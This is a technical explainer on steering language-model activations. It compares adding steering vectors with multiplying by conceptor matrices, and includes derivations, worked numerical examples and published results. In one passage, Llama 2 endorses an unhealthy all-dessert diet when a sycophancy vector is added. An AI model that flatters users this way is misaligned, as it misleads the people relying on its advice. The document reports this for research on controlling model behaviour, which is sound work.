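# Conceptors for steering language models, compared with steering by vector addition

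## Activation vectors and steering by addition

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while generating text, without changing its trained weights. Usually, an engineer adds one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state. A conceptor is a matrix that multiplies the internal state instead. It is computed from a set of recorded internal states, and it keeps the directions in which the set is large and shrinks the others. How much this improves on addition depends on how well addition already works. In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) took the idea from older work on recurrent neural networks and compared it with addition on large language models.

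### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of d numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has 28 of them. Each layer holds attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. None of these parts overwrites the list; each one adds its output to it. For the last token of a prompt, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer ℓ as

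h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_(ℓj)

where m_ℓ is the output of the feed-forward network and a_(ℓj) the output of attention head j. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation vector, h, and d reaches 8,192 in a model as large as Llama 2 70B. After the final layer the model converts the last token's h into a probability for every possible next token.

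Every later layer reads the same running sum, so a vector added at layer ℓ reaches all the layers after it. The method also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a concept such as positive sentiment corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction in the d-dimensional space.

### Three ways to compute the vector

Additive steering runs as follows.

1. Collect example prompts that show the behaviour. For the task of giving antonyms, one prompt might be "hot:cold, old:".
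2. Run the model on them and record h at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average the recorded vectors and, in two of the three variants below, subtract another average. The result is the steering vector v.
4. On a new prompt, let the model compute as far as that layer, replace h by h + βv, and let it continue.

Steering by addition involves no training, but the engineer has to search for a good layer and strength β. Papers differ on which tokens receive the vector.

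The simplest v is the plain mean of the N recorded vectors:

v = (1/N) Σ_i h_i

This has a known defect. Activation vectors do not scatter evenly around zero; they sit off to one side, in much the same direction whatever the text is about. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, split each recorded vector into h_i = s_i f + b + e_i. Here f is the direction of the behaviour, s_i its strength in example i, b the offset that all activations share, and e_i whatever is peculiar to the example. If the e_i are independent and centred on zero, they average out, and the plain mean approaches s̄f + b, where s̄ is the average strength. The b in that sum is large and has nothing to do with the behaviour. So they estimate b by averaging activations over general text, and subtract it:

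v = mean(target examples) − mean(general text)

They demonstrated the defect on GPT-2 XL by building vectors from fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and finding the vocabulary items each vector most resembled. The three plain means all most resembled the same five words, "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After mean-centring, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports vector gave "victorious" and "triumph". On GPT-J, mean-centring raised average accuracy over six word tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating into French. Mean-centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset at a layer did not predict how much it helped, so the explanation of why it works is incomplete.

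The variant in widest use subtracts an opposite in place of a background. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a paper that much of the literature cites as Rimsky et al., define the difference-in-means vector as

v = mean(examples with the behaviour) − mean(contrasting examples)

The shared offset b appears in both means and cancels, which Jorgensen and colleagues suspect is part of why contrastive methods work. Panickssery and colleagues built each pair from a question with two answer options, appending "A" to one copy and "B" to the other. The prompts in a pair differ by only that letter, so most irrelevant differences cancel too. They recorded h at that letter and, to steer the model, added v at every token after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea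 with the sycophancy vector added at strength 2 and advised against it with the vector subtracted at the same strength.

A made-up case with d = 2 shows what the subtractions do. Suppose activations average (10, 1) on general text, (10, 5) on cheerful text and (10, −3) on gloomy text. The first entry is then the shared offset, and the second varies with mood. A new prompt gives h = (9, 1), and β is 1.

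| Steering vector | v | h + v | Second entry ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (9, 1) | 0.11 |
| Plain mean | (10, 5) | (19, 6) | 0.32 |
| Mean-centred | (0, 4) | (9, 5) | 0.56 |
| Difference-in-means | (0, 8) | (9, 9) | 1.00 |

The last column matters because transformer layers rescale the activation vector to a standard size before using it, which leaves mainly the proportions between its components. Adding the plain mean mostly increases the offset. A larger β does not fix this. At β = 2 the ratio is 11/29, or 0.38, and it stays below 0.5 however large β grows, because the direction of h + βv only approaches that of (10, 5). With the mean-centred vector, the ratio exceeds 0.5 at β = 1. The difference-in-means vector here points the same way as the mean-centred vector but is twice as long, so strengths from different papers are not comparable unless the lengths of the vectors are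 known. If the gloomy examples had also happened to be shorter texts, with a mean of (7, −3), the difference-in-means vector would have been (3, 8), and steering would have affected whatever varies with text length as well as mood. Closely matched pairs guard against this.

### Function vectors

A function vector is a steering vector for a task that maps an input to an output, such as country to capital. Todd and colleagues found that when a prompt lists several worked examples of a task, the model's activations encode the task, and that adding this encoding to an unrelated prompt can make the model perform it. They first used the mean of last-token activations as the encoding. Adding this mean at layer 12 of GPT-J made the model produce antonyms for 24.3% of words, with no examples in the prompt.

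Their own estimator is more selective. For each attention head they compute its average output over prompts that demonstrate the task. Then they take prompts with shuffled answers, from which the model can learn nothing useful, overwrite one head's output with its stored average, and measure how far the probability of the correct answer rises. They average that rise over tasks and prompts, rank the heads, and keep the best, which in GPT-J means 10 out of 448. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for the task:

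v = Σ_(heads kept) ā_(ℓj)

At layer 9 of GPT-J, with no examples in the prompt, average accuracy over six tasks was 5.5% without steering, 9.5% with the plain mean and 57.5% with the function vector. Layer 9 is probably a poor layer for the plain mean, which reached 29.2% at layer 15 in Jorgensen and colleagues' experiments, but the gap is still large.

Postmus and Abreu also use the name "function vector" for the plain mean, which makes it easy to confuse with the estimator built from selected heads. Their additive baselines are the plain mean, taken over 100 prompts of ten word pairs each, and a mean-centred version whose background comes from 200 short web texts. They tried eight values of β from 0.5 to 5 at every layer and kept the best. Mean-centring raised the additive score on capitals from 32.0% to 63.9%. They did not test the estimator built from selected heads, so their comparison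 can only show an improvement over the simpler way of computing the added vector.

### Reliability and the cost in text quality

Additive steering is still a standard tool. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) lists refusal, personality, factuality and uncertainty among the things researchers have controlled with it, and uses difference-in-means vectors in its own experiments. Researchers have also recently found a good deal of evidence on where additive steering fails.

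Early tests showed that adding a vector does not always steer a model as intended. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 13B, adding the corrigibility vector (corrigibility is a model's willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the average probability of the answer matching the behavior from 0.57 to 0.83, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered it, from 0.63 to 0.60. Even a vector that works on average can fail on individual prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely across samples and was often the opposite of the one intended.

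*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) investigates why steering is unreliable, using 36 behaviour datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. A behaviour is more likely to steer well if, in the training examples, the differences within pairs point in similar directions and the positive and negative examples separate cleanly along the line between their means. Where neither holds, Braun's explanation is that the model does not represent the behaviour as a single direction, so no fixed vector can approximate it well. The evidence is correlational, but the explanation is plausible because steering by addition assumes a single direction, and it motivates methods that describe more than one.

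Results also fail to carry over between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors built from selected attention heads on 11 word tasks and up to 36 models. With default settings, steering without examples reached 90% of the same model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt in 20% of the model-task combinations. A wide search over strength and number of heads raised this to 52%. They did not test difference-in-means vectors, so the finding applies to additive steering of word tasks, and only by analogy to sentiment or personality.

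The weakest results for difference-in-means come from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which two Gemma 2 models must work each of 500 concepts into their answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model grades every answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Prompting for the concept scored 0.894 on average, while adding the difference-in-means vector scored 0.239. Yet the same vector was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contains the concept, so a direction that detects a concept well can evidently still be poor at steering the output.

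The gap in scores is weaker evidence against addition itself than it appears, because ReFT-r1, another method in the benchmark, also steers by adding a single vector and scored 0.543. ReFT-r1 learns its vector by gradient descent, but training does not guarantee a good score, since a different trained vector came last at 0.026. Wu and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many labelled features, steer worse than difference-in-means. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenge this finding in *Steering LLMs?*. They report that with better selection and labelling of features, sparse autoencoders come close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Their work does not change the difference-in-means result, but it suggests that the choice of direction matters a great deal.

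Vector addition works better for broad properties of a text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used difference-in-means vectors to control the sentiment, readability and topic of summaries written by 13 models. When a one-billion-parameter Llama summarized news articles, average sentiment was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism. Steering gave 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompting matched steering. Combining the two gave the strongest control and the best trade-off between control and text quality.

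Output quality falls as β rises. Beyond a strength of about 2, the summaries first acquired invented facts that suited the target mood, then collapsed into repeated words, the typical form of degenerate output. Larger models could be steered more strongly before this happened. Panickssery and colleagues had already capped their multipliers for this reason, and Wu and colleagues found that every increase in strength made answers less relevant to the instruction. Quality can also fall before steering brings much benefit. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* presents Activation Addition, a method from Turner and colleagues that computes v from a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". On a set of posts from the forum /pol/, it cut measured toxicity from 0.323 to 0.305, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 19.3 to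 48.0.

β is also hard to set because equal increases in it can change the probability of a behaviour by very different amounts. Bigelow and colleagues model steering as a shift in the behaviour's log-odds proportional to β, and their model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out results for five personas on Llama 3.1 8B. Under this model, moving the log-odds from −4 to −2 raises the probability from about 2% to 12%, while moving them from −1 to +1 raises it from 27% to 73%. An engineer who raises β gradually may therefore see little change at first and then a sudden switch.

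Additive steering also adds the same vector to every activation, including those that already show the behaviour. Braun and colleagues tried leaving the vector out for any token whose activation already lay further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This damaged the summaries less but also weakened control.

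## How a conceptor describes a set of activations

A steering vector reduces a set of recorded activations to a single point, such as their mean. Averaging discards how far and in which directions the activations spread. A conceptor keeps part of that information. Jaeger derived conceptors for small recurrent networks in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014), ten years before Postmus and Abreu used them to steer language models.

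### Recalling one pattern out of several

In a recurrent network the neurons feed back into one another, so the state at each time step depends on the state before it. Jaeger's introductory example has 100 neurons with random connections. The list x of their activations changes by the rule

x(n+1) = tanh(W x(n) + W_in p(n+1) + b)

where p is an input signal, W holds the connections among the neurons, W_in holds the connections from the input, and b is a fixed bias. The function tanh squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. Jaeger fed the network four signals in turn and recorded 1,000 states for each. Two were sine waves with periods of about 8.83 and 9.83 steps, and two were slightly different random patterns that repeat every five steps.

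He wanted one set of connections W that could reproduce any of the four signals on demand, without input. Storing the signals is easier than recalling a chosen one. Linear regression finds a new W that gives each neuron, from its neighbours alone, roughly what it used to receive from its neighbours and the input together. If W stores only one signal, the network reproduces it when left to run, but if W stores all four, the network behaves unpredictably, because all four are compatible with W and nothing in the update rule selects one.

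To select one, Jaeger relied on the fact that each signal drives the network through its own part of the 100-dimensional space. A five-step pattern takes the network through five states again and again, and those states extend in only five directions. If one projects the state onto those five directions after every update, the network should stay with that pattern. This does not work for the sine waves. Their states extend in all 100 directions, although in most of them by tiny amounts, so a projection onto every direction they use changes nothing. One could keep only the largest directions, but Jaeger considered the choice of how many to keep essentially arbitrary. So he looked for a matrix that leaves the large directions almost unchanged and fades out the small ones, with one setting for where the fading begins. He computed such a matrix C for each signal and put it into the loop:

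x(n+1) = C tanh(W x(n) + b)

With a signal's own C applied, the network reproduced that signal with mean squared errors between about 0.00001 and 0.004. The matrices even separated the two sine waves from each other, and the two five-step patterns from each other.

Storing a separate matrix for every pattern takes a lot of memory, since a matrix for d neurons has d² entries. *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Diagonal Conceptors* (de Jong, 2021) gives the size of a matrix as 8 megabytes for 1,000 neurons and 200 megabytes for 5,000, and tests a smaller version with one factor per neuron. The smaller version recalled patterns as accurately as the full matrix but was somewhat less stable, and it needs a different training procedure. Postmus and Abreu kept the full matrix.

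### Deriving the formula

For a language model, the recorded network states become N activation vectors h_1, …, h_N, taken from example prompts at one layer. The conceptor is the d × d matrix C that minimises

(1/N) Σ_i ‖h_i − C h_i‖² + α⁻² ‖C‖²

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The first term measures how badly C reproduces the set. On its own it would be smallest for the identity matrix I, which returns every vector unchanged. The second term penalises large entries and on its own would be smallest for C = 0. The aperture α sets the balance between them. Jaeger describes the result as a regularised identity map.

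Let R = XᵀX/N be the second-moment matrix of the set. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, and with it the whole cost becomes

tr(R) − 2 tr(CR) + tr(CRCᵀ) + α⁻² tr(CCᵀ)

At the minimum the derivative with respect to C is zero:

−2R + 2CR + 2α⁻²C = 0

Hence C(R + α⁻²I) = R, and so

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

The inverse always exists because R's eigenvalues are all nonnegative, and adding α⁻²I makes them positive. For the same reason, the cost function has only one minimum.

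The formula is easier to read one direction at a time. R has d eigenvectors u_1, …, u_d at right angles to one another. Its eigenvalue λ_j is the average, over the set, of the squared component along u_j. So √λ_j is the typical size of the activations in that direction. Multiplying u_j by R gives λ_j u_j, and multiplying it by R + α⁻²I gives (λ_j + α⁻²) u_j, so

C u_j = c_j u_j, with c_j = λ_j / (λ_j + α⁻²)

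The conceptor has the same eigenvectors as R and scales the component along each one by a factor from 0 to just under 1. The objective is a sum over these directions, in which a direction scaled by c contributes λ(1 − c)² + α⁻²c². For λ = 4 and α = 1, this term is 4 if the direction is removed (c = 0) and 1 if it is kept in full (c = 1). Its minimum is 0.8, at c = 0.8.

Postmus and Abreu write the objective with a sum over the examples, whereas Jaeger uses an average. Taken literally, the sum multiplies the effective aperture by √N, which is 10 for their 100 prompts. But their formulas for R and C do include the average, and they describe using those formulas to compute the conceptors they tested, so their reported apertures mean the same as Jaeger's.

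### Aperture

Two directions with eigenvalues 4 and 0.25 show what the aperture does.

| α | α⁻² | Factor for λ = 4 | Factor for λ = 0.25 | Ratio of the factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 8.5 |

A direction keeps exactly half its size when λ = α⁻², which is when its typical size √λ equals 1/α. At the aperture Postmus and Abreu found best for GPT-J, α = 0.05, that point is λ = 400. Only directions in which the examples typically measure more than 20 keep more than half their size. (Their conclusion recommends α = 0.1 as a single value close to the best in all their experiments, which puts the halfway point at λ = 100.)

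A smaller aperture makes the filter more selective, but only up to a limit. When α⁻² is much larger than every eigenvalue, C is nearly α²R, and the ratio between two factors is nearly the ratio between their eigenvalues, here 16. Lowering α further only shrinks all the factors in the same proportion. A larger gain β, which multiplies the conceptor's output, undoes this shrinkage, so in this range α and β both control only the overall scale of the output.

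Jaeger took the term "aperture" from photography, where the light that reaches the film scales with the square of the lens opening's diameter. Computing a conceptor with aperture α gives the same matrix as multiplying every activation by α and computing it with aperture 1. This multiplication scales the signal's energy by α². The effect of an aperture therefore depends on the size of the activations. If one model's activations are ten times as large as another's, the same conceptor needs an aperture ten times smaller.

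Published values of the aperture α vary widely. For chaotic signals in a 500-neuron network, Jaeger got the best recall with apertures between 630 and 1,000. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses α = 10 to measure how sentiment and two other concepts occupy the layers of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models.

| Use | α | λ at which half is kept | Typical size √λ |
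|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic signals, recurrent network | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Sine waves, recurrent network | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Sentiment, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Word tasks, GPT-J | 0.05 | 400 | 20 |

A tanh network has large apertures because its activations are small. Without the eigenvalues, we cannot tell what explains the gap between the two language-model rows. Either the activations differ greatly in size, or α = 10 lets through almost every direction in which the examples vary at all, while α = 0.05 suppresses most of them.

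Jaeger also proposed a way to choose α without inspecting the output. He measured attenuation, the share of the signal's energy that the conceptor removes at each step. As α rises, attenuation falls to a minimum and then climbs again, and recall was most accurate near the minimum. The minimum arises because the recurrent network computes its next state from the filtered one. The method does not work on a fixed set of recorded activations, because a larger α always removes less from them and minimising attenuation would always mean choosing the largest α available. Postmus and Abreu instead tried four values and compared accuracy.

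### How large the eigenvalues can be

After giving the formula for C, Postmus and Abreu list its eigenvalues case by case, but the list does not match the formula. The list gives λ/(λ + α⁻²) only for λ strictly between 0 and 1, gives 1 for λ = 1 at every aperture, and has no entry for λ above 1. At α = 0.05, the formula gives 1/401, or about 0.0025, for λ = 1 and nearly the same value for λ = 0.99, so the eigenvalue of C does not jump to 1 at λ = 1.

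Jaeger has a list with the same five cases, but his is about something else. It covers what happens to a factor s of an existing conceptor when one multiplies the aperture by γ:

s becomes s / (s + γ⁻²(1 − s))

Factors lie between 0 and 1, so no case above 1 is necessary. A factor of exactly 1 stays at 1 because the term 1 − s is zero. No finite set of data produces such a factor at a finite aperture, but the logical operation NOT does, by turning a factor of 0 into 1. Postmus and Abreu seem to have reused this list with λ in place of s. For the eigenvalues of R itself, Jaeger gives the plain formula with no upper limit on λ.

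There is also no reason to expect eigenvalues below 1 in a residual stream. The largest eigenvalue of R is at least the squared length of the mean activation. For every λ to be at most 1 in GPT-J, the mean activation, which has 4,096 entries, would need a length of at most 1, or about 0.016 per entry. That is unlikely, because activations share a large common offset. The aperture that worked best, α = 0.05, also suggests that some eigenvalues exceed 1. If none did, the conceptor would shrink every component to a four-hundredth of its size or less, and the gain of 2 that worked best on GPT-J would restore very little of that. This evidence is indirect, since Postmus and Abreu do not report the eigenvalues. The mistake probably did not affect their results, because computing C requires only the matrix formula, not the list.

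### What the ellipsoid is

Papers on conceptors usually draw them as ellipsoids. The ellipsoid is the set of vectors obtained by multiplying every vector in the unit ball (all vectors of length 1 or less) by C. It is centred at the origin, its axes point along the eigenvectors of R, and its semi-axes have lengths c_1, …, c_d, all below 1.

Activations can lie well outside this ellipsoid, although descriptions sometimes suggest that it encloses them. For example, *Adaptive control of recurrent neural networks using conceptors* (Pourcel, Goldmann et al., 2024) describes a conceptor as an ellipsoid that encapsulates the path of a network's states. With eigenvalues 4 and 0.25, a typical activation might be (2, 0.5). At α = 1 the conceptor's ellipse has semi-axes 0.8 and 0.2, so the activation lies well outside it. Even if the data were a thousand times larger, the ellipse would still fit inside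 the unit circle. An ellipse with semi-axes √λ, here 2 and 0.5, would reflect the size of the data.

Multiplying a vector by C scales it down but can leave it outside the ellipsoid. For example, (2, 0.5) becomes (1.6, 0.1), which is still outside. The second component falls from a quarter of the first to a sixteenth, so the vector turns towards the long axis. "Soft projection" means this combination of shrinking and turning, which works the same way on a vector of any length. In Jaeger's networks, tanh limits the states and C only scales them, although he writes that the conceptor clips the states to the ellipsoid.

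The ellipsoid is centred at the origin, so it also doesn't show which side of the origin the data came from. Flipping the sign of every activation leaves XᵀX, and therefore the conceptor, unchanged, but it would reverse a difference-in-means vector.

### Centred and uncentred activations

Where the origin lies relative to the data therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a set has mean (10, 0) and variance 1 in each direction, with no correlation between them. The activations then form a round cloud some distance from the origin, with no direction in which they vary more than in another. Yet

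R = diag(101, 1)

because R equals the covariance matrix plus the product of the mean with itself, and here the mean adds 10² to the first entry. At α = 1 the factors are 0.99 and 0.50. The ellipse is twice as long as it is wide, and its long axis records where the cloud is. If one subtracts the mean first, R is the identity matrix and both factors are 0.50.

Papers call R the correlation matrix or, loosely, the covariance matrix. It is a covariance matrix only if the set's own mean has been subtracted from each activation. Jaeger's definition omits this step, as does the standard conceptor of Postmus and Abreu.

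In a language model, the mean includes the shared offset, so an uncentred conceptor will usually have a long axis close to that offset, whichever behaviour the examples show. In the earlier made-up example, the mean was (10, 1) for general text and (10, 5) for cheerful text, where the first entry is the offset and the second is mood. We now assume the cheerful activations have variance 1 in each direction, again without correlation.

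| Subtracted before computing R | Eigenvalues of R | Direction of the long axis | Factors at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 126 and 1 | (10, 5), mostly offset | 0.99 and 0.50 |
| Mean of general text | 17 and 1 | (0, 1), mood | 0.94 and 0.50 |
| The set's own mean | 1 and 1 | None | 0.50 and 0.50 |

In their mean-centred version, Postmus and Abreu subtract the mean activation of general text. This removes the shared offset but leaves the distance between cheerful text and general text. The long axis then points along (0, 4), which is also the mean-centred steering vector. So this conceptor contains the direction that addition would use and any spread of the examples around it.

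Subtracting the set's own mean removes that direction too, unless the examples vary along it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses centred activations, which make R a true covariance matrix. The paper notes that such a conceptor describes how examples of a trait differ from one another, and that the fitting does not separate them from examples of the opposite trait. In the table's last row, cheerful and gloomy text with the same spread would give identical conceptors.

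In real activations, the spread differs from one direction to another and may be large in directions unrelated to the behaviour, for example because the prompts vary in length or topic. The long axis can then reflect this variation even after one has subtracted the right background. Such variation tends to average out in a steering vector, but not in R, because R averages squares.

### A hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions

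For GPT-J, Postmus and Abreu compute each conceptor from 100 prompts, and each activation has 4,096 entries. One hundred vectors can span at most 100 directions. R then has rank at most 100, which means that at least 3,996 of its eigenvalues are zero, and C multiplies those directions by zero at every finite aperture. An equivalent form of the formula makes this visible:

C = Xᵀ (XXᵀ + Nα⁻²I)⁻¹ X

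Whatever vector one multiplies by C, the result is a weighted sum of the 100 recorded activations. (This form also requires the inverse of a 100 × 100 matrix only, where the usual one requires the inverse of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.)

As α grows, C approaches the identity matrix only if the examples span the whole space, a condition that papers often omit. With 100 prompts, C approaches a projection onto the span of the recorded activations, and it removes everything outside that span at any aperture. Jaeger observed the same with his five-step patterns, for which a large aperture turned the conceptor into a projection onto five directions.

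The five-step pattern uses only five directions, so recording more states would not add another. In a language model, though, the limit of 100 comes from the number of prompts. Another hundred prompts would almost certainly add directions, and some of the 3,996 that the conceptor removes may matter for the behaviour, or for fluent text in general. Postmus and Abreu name the need for many examples as a limitation of the method. A mean is also less accurate with few examples, but adding it leaves an activation unchanged along directions outside the sample.

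The complement I − C instead multiplies every direction orthogonal to the examples by 1, so it can only alter the part of an activation that lies within their span.

### Principal components and Gaussian fits

Principal component analysis finds the same kind of directions as a conceptor and is much better known. It usually subtracts the set's mean, computes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and keeps the k with the largest eigenvalues. Used as a filter, it multiplies those k directions by 1 and all others by 0. For data with zero mean and eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 along five directions, the two methods compare as follows.

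| Eigenvalue | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components, k = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conceptor, α = 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

A conceptor has the advantage of having no sharp cut-off. It scales two directions of almost equal size by almost equal factors, whereas a cut-off between them would keep one and delete the other because of sampling noise. Jaeger objected that the choice of k is arbitrary, but the user of a conceptor still has to choose α, which is also arbitrary, although changing it has a less abrupt effect.

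The transition is also gradual, since an eigenvalue has to grow 81-fold to raise its factor from 0.1 to 0.9. In Jaeger's networks the eigenvalues fell off roughly exponentially, so most factors were close to 0 or 1. Whether that holds in a language model depends on the eigenvalues and the aperture. If the largest eigenvalues are near α⁻² or below it, the conceptor weakens even the directions it is supposed to keep, and a gain above 1 has to compensate.

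A Gaussian fit describes the set by its mean and its covariance matrix separately, so it can distinguish sets that share a conceptor. For example, the round cloud around (10, 0) and a long thin cloud around the origin with variances 101 and 1 both give the matrix diag(101, 1), and therefore the same conceptor. R can be recovered from C and α, as R = α⁻²C(I − C)⁻¹, but this does not show how much of R came from the mean. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues mention an earlier steering method, by Singh and colleagues, that uses the mean and covariance the conceptor merges. It transforms activations so that both match those of a target set.

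A conceptor has a practical advantage over a fitted Gaussian when there are fewer examples than dimensions. With 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the Gaussian has no ordinary density without some correction. The conceptor's formula already includes such a correction, the term α⁻²I.

A conceptor is the best linear method for removing random noise with variance α⁻² in every direction from the set of activations it was fitted to. Suppose we add such noise to each activation and look for the matrix C that best recovers the original. The noise adds α⁻²‖C‖² to the expected squared error, which makes that error identical to the conceptor's objective. If the activations follow a Gaussian with mean zero, no nonlinear method does better on average. If their mean is not zero, the best procedure is to subtract the mean, multiply by the conceptor of the centred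 data, and add the mean back. This gives some grounds for centring, at least if the aim is to restore activations that resemble the examples. Steering has a different aim. It usually starts from an ordinary activation from another kind of text, and the difference between that activation and the examples may not behave like random noise.

### Quota

It is often useful to have one number for how much of the space a conceptor lets through. Jaeger defined the quota as the average of its d factors:

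q = (c_1 + … + c_d)/d = tr(C)/d

The quota is 0 if C removes everything and approaches 1 as C approaches the identity. With factors 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.5. Jaeger used it to measure how full a network's memory was. He stored periodic patterns one after another in a network of 100 neurons and merged their conceptors as he went. Repeats of earlier patterns added nothing to the merged conceptor's quota. When the quota reached 0.99, the network could no longer store a new pattern accurately.

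The quota is usually small in a language model because it cannot exceed the number of examples divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, that limit is about 0.024. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also report the sum of the factors without dividing by d, which gives an effective number of directions, at most 200 for their 200 sentences. They use the quota to choose layers for steering, and prefer it to the share of variance in the top ten directions because it accounts for every eigenvalue, including medium-sized ones.

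The quota depends on the aperture and on both the shape and the size of the activations. In the example with eigenvalues 4 and 0.25, doubling every activation raises the quota from 0.5 to 0.72 at α = 1, although the proportions of the set stay the same. At a fixed aperture, one layer can therefore have a higher quota than another because its activations extend in more directions or because they are larger.

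## Multiplying by a conceptor and adding a vector compared

There are several ways to apply a conceptor to an activation. Some can impose a behaviour on any activation, as adding a vector does, while others can only strengthen or weaken what the activation already contains.

### Three forms of conceptor steering

Postmus and Abreu mainly use replacement, which swaps the activation for the conceptor's output times a gain:

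h' = βCh

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also test interpolation, where β is a mixing weight between the original activation and the filtered one:

h' = (1 − β)h + βCh

The centred form subtracts a reference point μ from the activation, multiplies the difference by the conceptor, and adds μ back. Postmus and Abreu use this form for their mean-centred conceptors.

h' = βC(h − μ) + μ

Along an eigenvector u_j, where the conceptor's factor is c_j, the forms act as follows.

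| Form | Factor along u_j | Factor outside the span of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1, plus a fixed amount | 1, plus a fixed amount (usually small) |
| Replacement | βc_j | 0 |
| Interpolation | 1 − β(1 − c_j) | 1 − β |
| Centred | βc_j, on the distance from μ | 0, on the distance from μ |

Replacement makes a direction larger only if βc_j exceeds 1. In terms of the data, this means

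λ_j > α⁻² / (β − 1)

With the settings that worked best on GPT-J, α = 0.05 and β = 2, a direction grows only if its λ is above 400, the value at which the conceptor alone halves it. On GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, the best gain was β = 1, at which no direction can grow because every c_j is below 1. Interpolation with β between 0 and 1 cannot enlarge any direction either.

A map that only shrinks activations can still strengthen a behaviour, because layers rescale the activation before using it and so respond mainly to the relative sizes of its components. Under replacement, β does not change these relative sizes, but it does affect how large the edited activation is compared with what later layers add. For example, suppose h has length 100 and the next layer adds a vector of length 10. If steering shrinks h to length 50, the next layer still adds a vector of about length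 10, which now counts for twice as much.

Replacement deletes whatever lies outside the span of the examples, whereas interpolation keeps part of it. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used mixing weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which keep 60%, 40% and 20% of it. They counted a setting as degenerate if its average output was more than twice as long as the unsteered output, since repetitive text tends to run on until it hits the length limit. By that measure, 38% of the replacement settings and 13% of the interpolation settings were degenerate. The replacement runs included gains up to 10, so some of the difference may come from stronger steering, although the researchers attribute it mainly to the choice between replacement and interpolation.

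### The same activations under each form

In the made-up example from the earlier sections, each activation has two entries, a shared offset and a mood. General text averages (10, 1), cheerful text (10, 5) and gloomy text (10, −3), each with variance 1 in both directions. The comparison steers three activations towards cheerfulness: a gloomy one (9, −1), a neutral one (9, 1) and a mildly cheerful one (9, 3). Addition uses the mean-centred vector (0, 4). The conceptors come from the cheerful examples at α = 1, and the centred form subtracts the mean of general text.

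| Form | Gloomy (9, −1) | Neutral (9, 1) | Cheerful (9, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, β = 1 | (9, 3) | (9, 5) | (9, 7) |
| Replacement, β = 1 | (7.8, 1.2) | (8.2, 2.4) | (8.6, 3.6) |
| Replacement, β = 2 | (15.7, 2.3) | (16.5, 4.7) | (17.3, 7.1) |
| Interpolation, β = 0.5 | (8.4, 0.1) | (8.6, 1.7) | (8.8, 3.3) |
| Centred, β = 1 | (9.5, −0.9) | (9.5, 1.0) | (9.5, 2.9) |
| Centred, β = 2 | (9.0, −2.8) | (9.0, 1.0) | (9.0, 4.8) |

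Replacement raises the mood of all three activations relative to the offset, and even turns the gloomy one positive. This looks odd for a map that only scales directions. The explanation is that the conceptor's long axis is (10, 5), so mood is not one of its axes. Written out, the matrix is

C = [0.89, 0.20; 0.20, 0.60]

and the neutral activation's new mood is 0.20 × 9 + 0.60 × 1, or 2.4. Most of that comes from the offset. In the cheerful examples a large offset always goes together with a positive mood, and the matrix has picked up this association. Since every activation carries the offset, the matrix adds about 1.8 to the mood each time, much as a steering vector would. It also narrows the existing differences in mood, from 4 between the gloomy and the cheerful activation to 2.4.

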